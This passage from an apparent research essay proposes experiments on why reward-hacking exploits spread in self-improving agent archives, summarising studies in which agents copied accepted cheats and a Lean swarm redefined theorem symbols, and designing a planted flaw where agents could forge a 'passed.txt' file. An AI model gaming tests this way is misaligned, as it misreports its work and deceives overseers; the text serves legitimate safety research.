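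Eicher also tried several remedies. Gradually improving the link between test signal and true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Combining both remedies with random mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised true value and left test scores about the same. The remedies may reinforce each other less than Eicher suggests, because mutation alone raised test scores by 0.150, which could have offset the 0.101 lost through better detection. Testing the remedies in pairs would help to settle this, but Eicher did not do so.

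The simulation has most of what the archives lack: a trait defined in advance and measured in every model, a test with a known flaw, and 50 runs per setting. Setting β to zero would also provide a neutral control with almost no extra effort, because parents would then be chosen at random. But the simulation's mutations are drawn at random from a pool of beliefs, so it omits proposal bias, the main alternative to selection as an explanation for exploits.

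### Spreading without inheritance

An exploit can also become common without reproduction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. They were not allowed to write code that treated the test's inputs as a special case, and were instructed to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

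Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All these agents ran on the same model with fixed weights, and none descended from another, so the cheat spread because agents read about it in the record.

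Models responded very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Vaid changed one thing at a time to find out what the agents were responding to. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Wording also affected lone agents, which had no cheat to copy. When their instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

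The most relevant result for archives is that cheating carried over more within a conversation than through notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first problem's record went on to a new problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. On the new problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. With 168 agents in each group, a rough 95% interval for that difference is −3 to 17 percentage points, so the notes may have passed on little or nothing. A variant in an archive is more like the fresh agent, because it inherits files and not its parent's conversation. Those files could still contain a much more explicit instruction to cheat than the notes did.

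Copying can also spread an exploit that nobody planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents writing proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One agent found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

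An experiment on inheritance therefore has to control what the models read. The DGM is a good starting point because its prompts, unlike AlphaEvolve's, contain no code from other lineages.

### An altered DGM experiment

The experiment could use Polyglot, because testing on it takes few resources, and plant one flaw in the evaluator. For example, the test program could create a file called "passed.txt" whenever an agent's solution passes, and the scoring program could count a task as solved if the file exists. An agent could then get credit by creating the file itself, which the instructions would forbid. A separate program, which the agent's code can't reach, would run the tests on a clean copy of the solution to get the true score. Forging the file would do no damage outside the experiment.

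The loophole should work on only some of the tasks, because the DGM excludes agents with perfect scores from becoming parents. If the loophole works on 15 of 50 tasks, an agent that honestly solves 14% of the tasks can raise its score to about 40%. Under the DGM's formula, that agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent as an honest agent that also solves 14% and has the same number of children. Every variant should also take the same 50 tasks. The DGM normally gives a Polyglot agent the larger test only if it solves over 40% of the first ten, so using the loophole would affect how thoroughly an agent was tested.

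There would be three ways to choose parents:

- **Flawed score:** the DGM's usual formula, using the score that the loophole can raise.
- **True score:** the same formula, using the score from the separate program.
- **Random:** no use of scores, but the usual preference for agents with few children.

Half of the runs in each group would let the models read the scoring code and half would hide it, giving six arms. Models that can read the code should not be able to edit it, so that visibility is the only difference between the halves. The models should also get the same kind of feedback under all three rules, including the flawed results. If o1 saw true scores in one arm and flawed scores in another, the arms would differ in feedback as well as selection, and Vaid's results suggest that small differences in feedback can have large effects.

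A monitor outside the agent's code would record whether each variant forged the file. If a variant no longer runs, researchers would search its code instead.

Each working variant would also take a held-out test with a different flaw, such as the problems with wrong expected answers that Vaid used. The experiment would not use the results to choose parents or include them in the models' prompts. An agent that had only learned to create "passed.txt" would gain nothing from doing so on this test. If evolved agents cheated on it more often than the starting agent, their harnesses would have acquired a more general tendency to cheat, because the underlying model is the same.

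The main result needs an exact definition before the runs begin. For example, the exploit could count as having spread if more than half of the last 20 new variants forge the file. Looking only at the agent with the highest flawed score would be a mistake, because that agent would probably forge the file in any run where at least one agent did, even if parents were chosen at random and the exploit had hardly spread.

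A deliberate experiment could usefully follow Vaid's procedure, in which a written protocol fixed the sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code before each experiment. It would also need a pilot, because in Vaid's first experiment only 78% of the submissions flagged by the automatic detector were real cheats. After a revision, the figure was over 99% in the next six experiments.

### How to read the results

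| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The exploit spreads about equally often under all three rules | The models' proposals are the main cause |
| It spreads more often with the flawed score than with random choice | Selection on the flawed score helps it spread |
| It spreads less often with the true score than with random choice | Selecting for real skill works against it |
| It appears more often when the checker is visible, under every rule | Knowing how the test works leads the models to propose it |
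| It appears equally often under every rule but spreads only with the flawed score | The models supply the exploit and selection multiplies it |
| It spreads, but cheating on the held-out test stays the same | The agents have acquired one trick |
| It spreads, and cheating on the held-out test rises too | The harness has acquired a broader tendency to game tests |
| It never appears in any arm | The flaw is too hard to find, or the runs are too short |

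Several of these could be true at once. I would guess that visibility affects how often the exploit appears and the flawed score affects how far it spreads. But nobody has run the comparison, and the answer could depend on the model.

If the exploit spreads with both the true score and the flawed one, the random arm can help explain why. The models' proposals are probably the cause if it also spreads under random choice, but if it doesn't, the exploit may be hitchhiking on useful changes.

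The last row would be the most frustrating result, and a pilot should make it less likely. Researchers could give the models the starting agent and the flawed evaluator, have them write a few hundred first-generation variants, and count how many forge the file. If almost none do, they can make the loophole easier to find. They should make it harder to find if almost all do, because selection could then barely increase the share that forge the file.

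### Restarting from before the exploit

An archive also lets researchers replay part of its history. Zhang and colleagues mention that stored lineages allow rollback, which they present as a safety measure. It would be just as useful for finding causes. Suppose that an exploit first appears in round 40:

1. Restore the archive as it stood after round 39, including every agent's score and number of children.
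2. Continue the run for 20 rounds, with new random draws and new outputs from the models.
3. Do this 20 times and count how often the exploit comes back.
4. Repeat the procedure from round 20, and again from the starting agent.

If the exploit often reappears in continuations from round 39 but seldom in continuations from the start, something in between made it likely. For example, a change to the agent's logging might have made the scoring file easy to access. If the exploit rarely reappears from any point, its first appearance was probably luck. Even so, 20 continuations without the exploit would be compatible with a chance of up to about 17% per continuation.

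Restarts can test selection separately from the exploit's origin. Researchers would put one cheating agent into an archive of honest ones, much as Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. For example, the archive might hold nine honest agents that score 14% and one cheat that scores 40%, none with children. If the models copy the exploit faithfully and never add it to an honest lineage, an average of two of the next 20 variants will carry it under random choice, and about 15 will under the DGM's formula with the flawed score. If random choice produced far fewer than two, the models would probably be removing the exploit as they rewrote the code.

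All the continuations share one history, so they reveal a lot about that archive but much less about archives in general. To generalize, researchers would have to repeat the exercise with several archives. They would also need the same versions of the models, because replacing a withdrawn model with a newer one would also change the proposals.

Weco has already restarted runs in this way, though for a different purpose. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a test of whether an evolved agent would be better at rewriting agents than the human-built one. The researchers started six new 50-step runs from agent 47 of the main run. The evolved agent did the rewriting in three, and the human-built agent did it in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and the researchers considered the test inconclusive. They wrote that enough further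 runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

### How many runs, and at what cost

Suppose that the exploit spreads in a share p₁ of runs in one arm and p₂ in another, and let p̄ be the average of the two. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.6, n is 22.3, so each arm needs 23 runs. Other differences give very different numbers:

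| Chance of spread in one arm | Chance in the other arm | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 20% | 60% | 23 |
| 20% | 80% | 10 |

The formula is an approximation, and an exact test would need a few more runs. Three runs per arm, the number Weco used, could detect only a very large difference in a yes-or-no result like this one.

Zhang and colleagues report that one SWE-bench run cost $22,000 and took two weeks. At that rate, two arms of 23 runs would cost about $1 million and take 92 weeks if run one after another. All six arms would cost about $3 million and take more than five years. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost the same. Random choice might be somewhat cheaper, since the reduced versions of the DGM cost about $10,000 per run.

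Testing on Polyglot would be far cheaper, at about $5 per agent, or $400 for 80 variants. Zhang and colleagues do not give a separate cost for writing the variants, but we can estimate it roughly from their other figures. In a reduced SWE-bench run, testing about 26 working agents at $350 each accounted for $9,100 of the $10,000 total. That leaves about $900 for writing 80 variants, or $11 each. These figures are rounded, so the real writing cost could be several times higher.

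If the held-out test costs as much as the ordinary one, a Polyglot run comes to about $1,700. The table also includes two smaller experiments:

| Experiment | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Repeat one rewrite 100 times and check each result for the exploit | $1,100 |
| Plant a cheat and produce 20 more variants, 10 times for each of two rules | $6,400 |
| Two full arms on Polyglot, 23 runs each | $78,000 |
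| Six full arms on Polyglot, 23 runs each | $235,000 |
| Two full arms on SWE-bench, 23 runs each | $1 million |

The first two experiments seem to offer the most information for the effort. Repeating a rewrite measures how often the models propose the exploit, and planting a cheat measures how selection affects it. Only full runs can show how exploits build up over many rounds, or whether the models propose more of them as honest improvements run out.

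I would start the full runs with two arms, flawed score and random choice, both with the checker visible. Exploits seem to be more common when the models can read the checker, so these arms are the least likely to leave us with nothing to compare. If selection makes a clear difference, I would add the true-score arm next to see whether a better evaluator removes the problem. SWE-bench could wait until there is a result on Polyglot worth checking on harder tasks.
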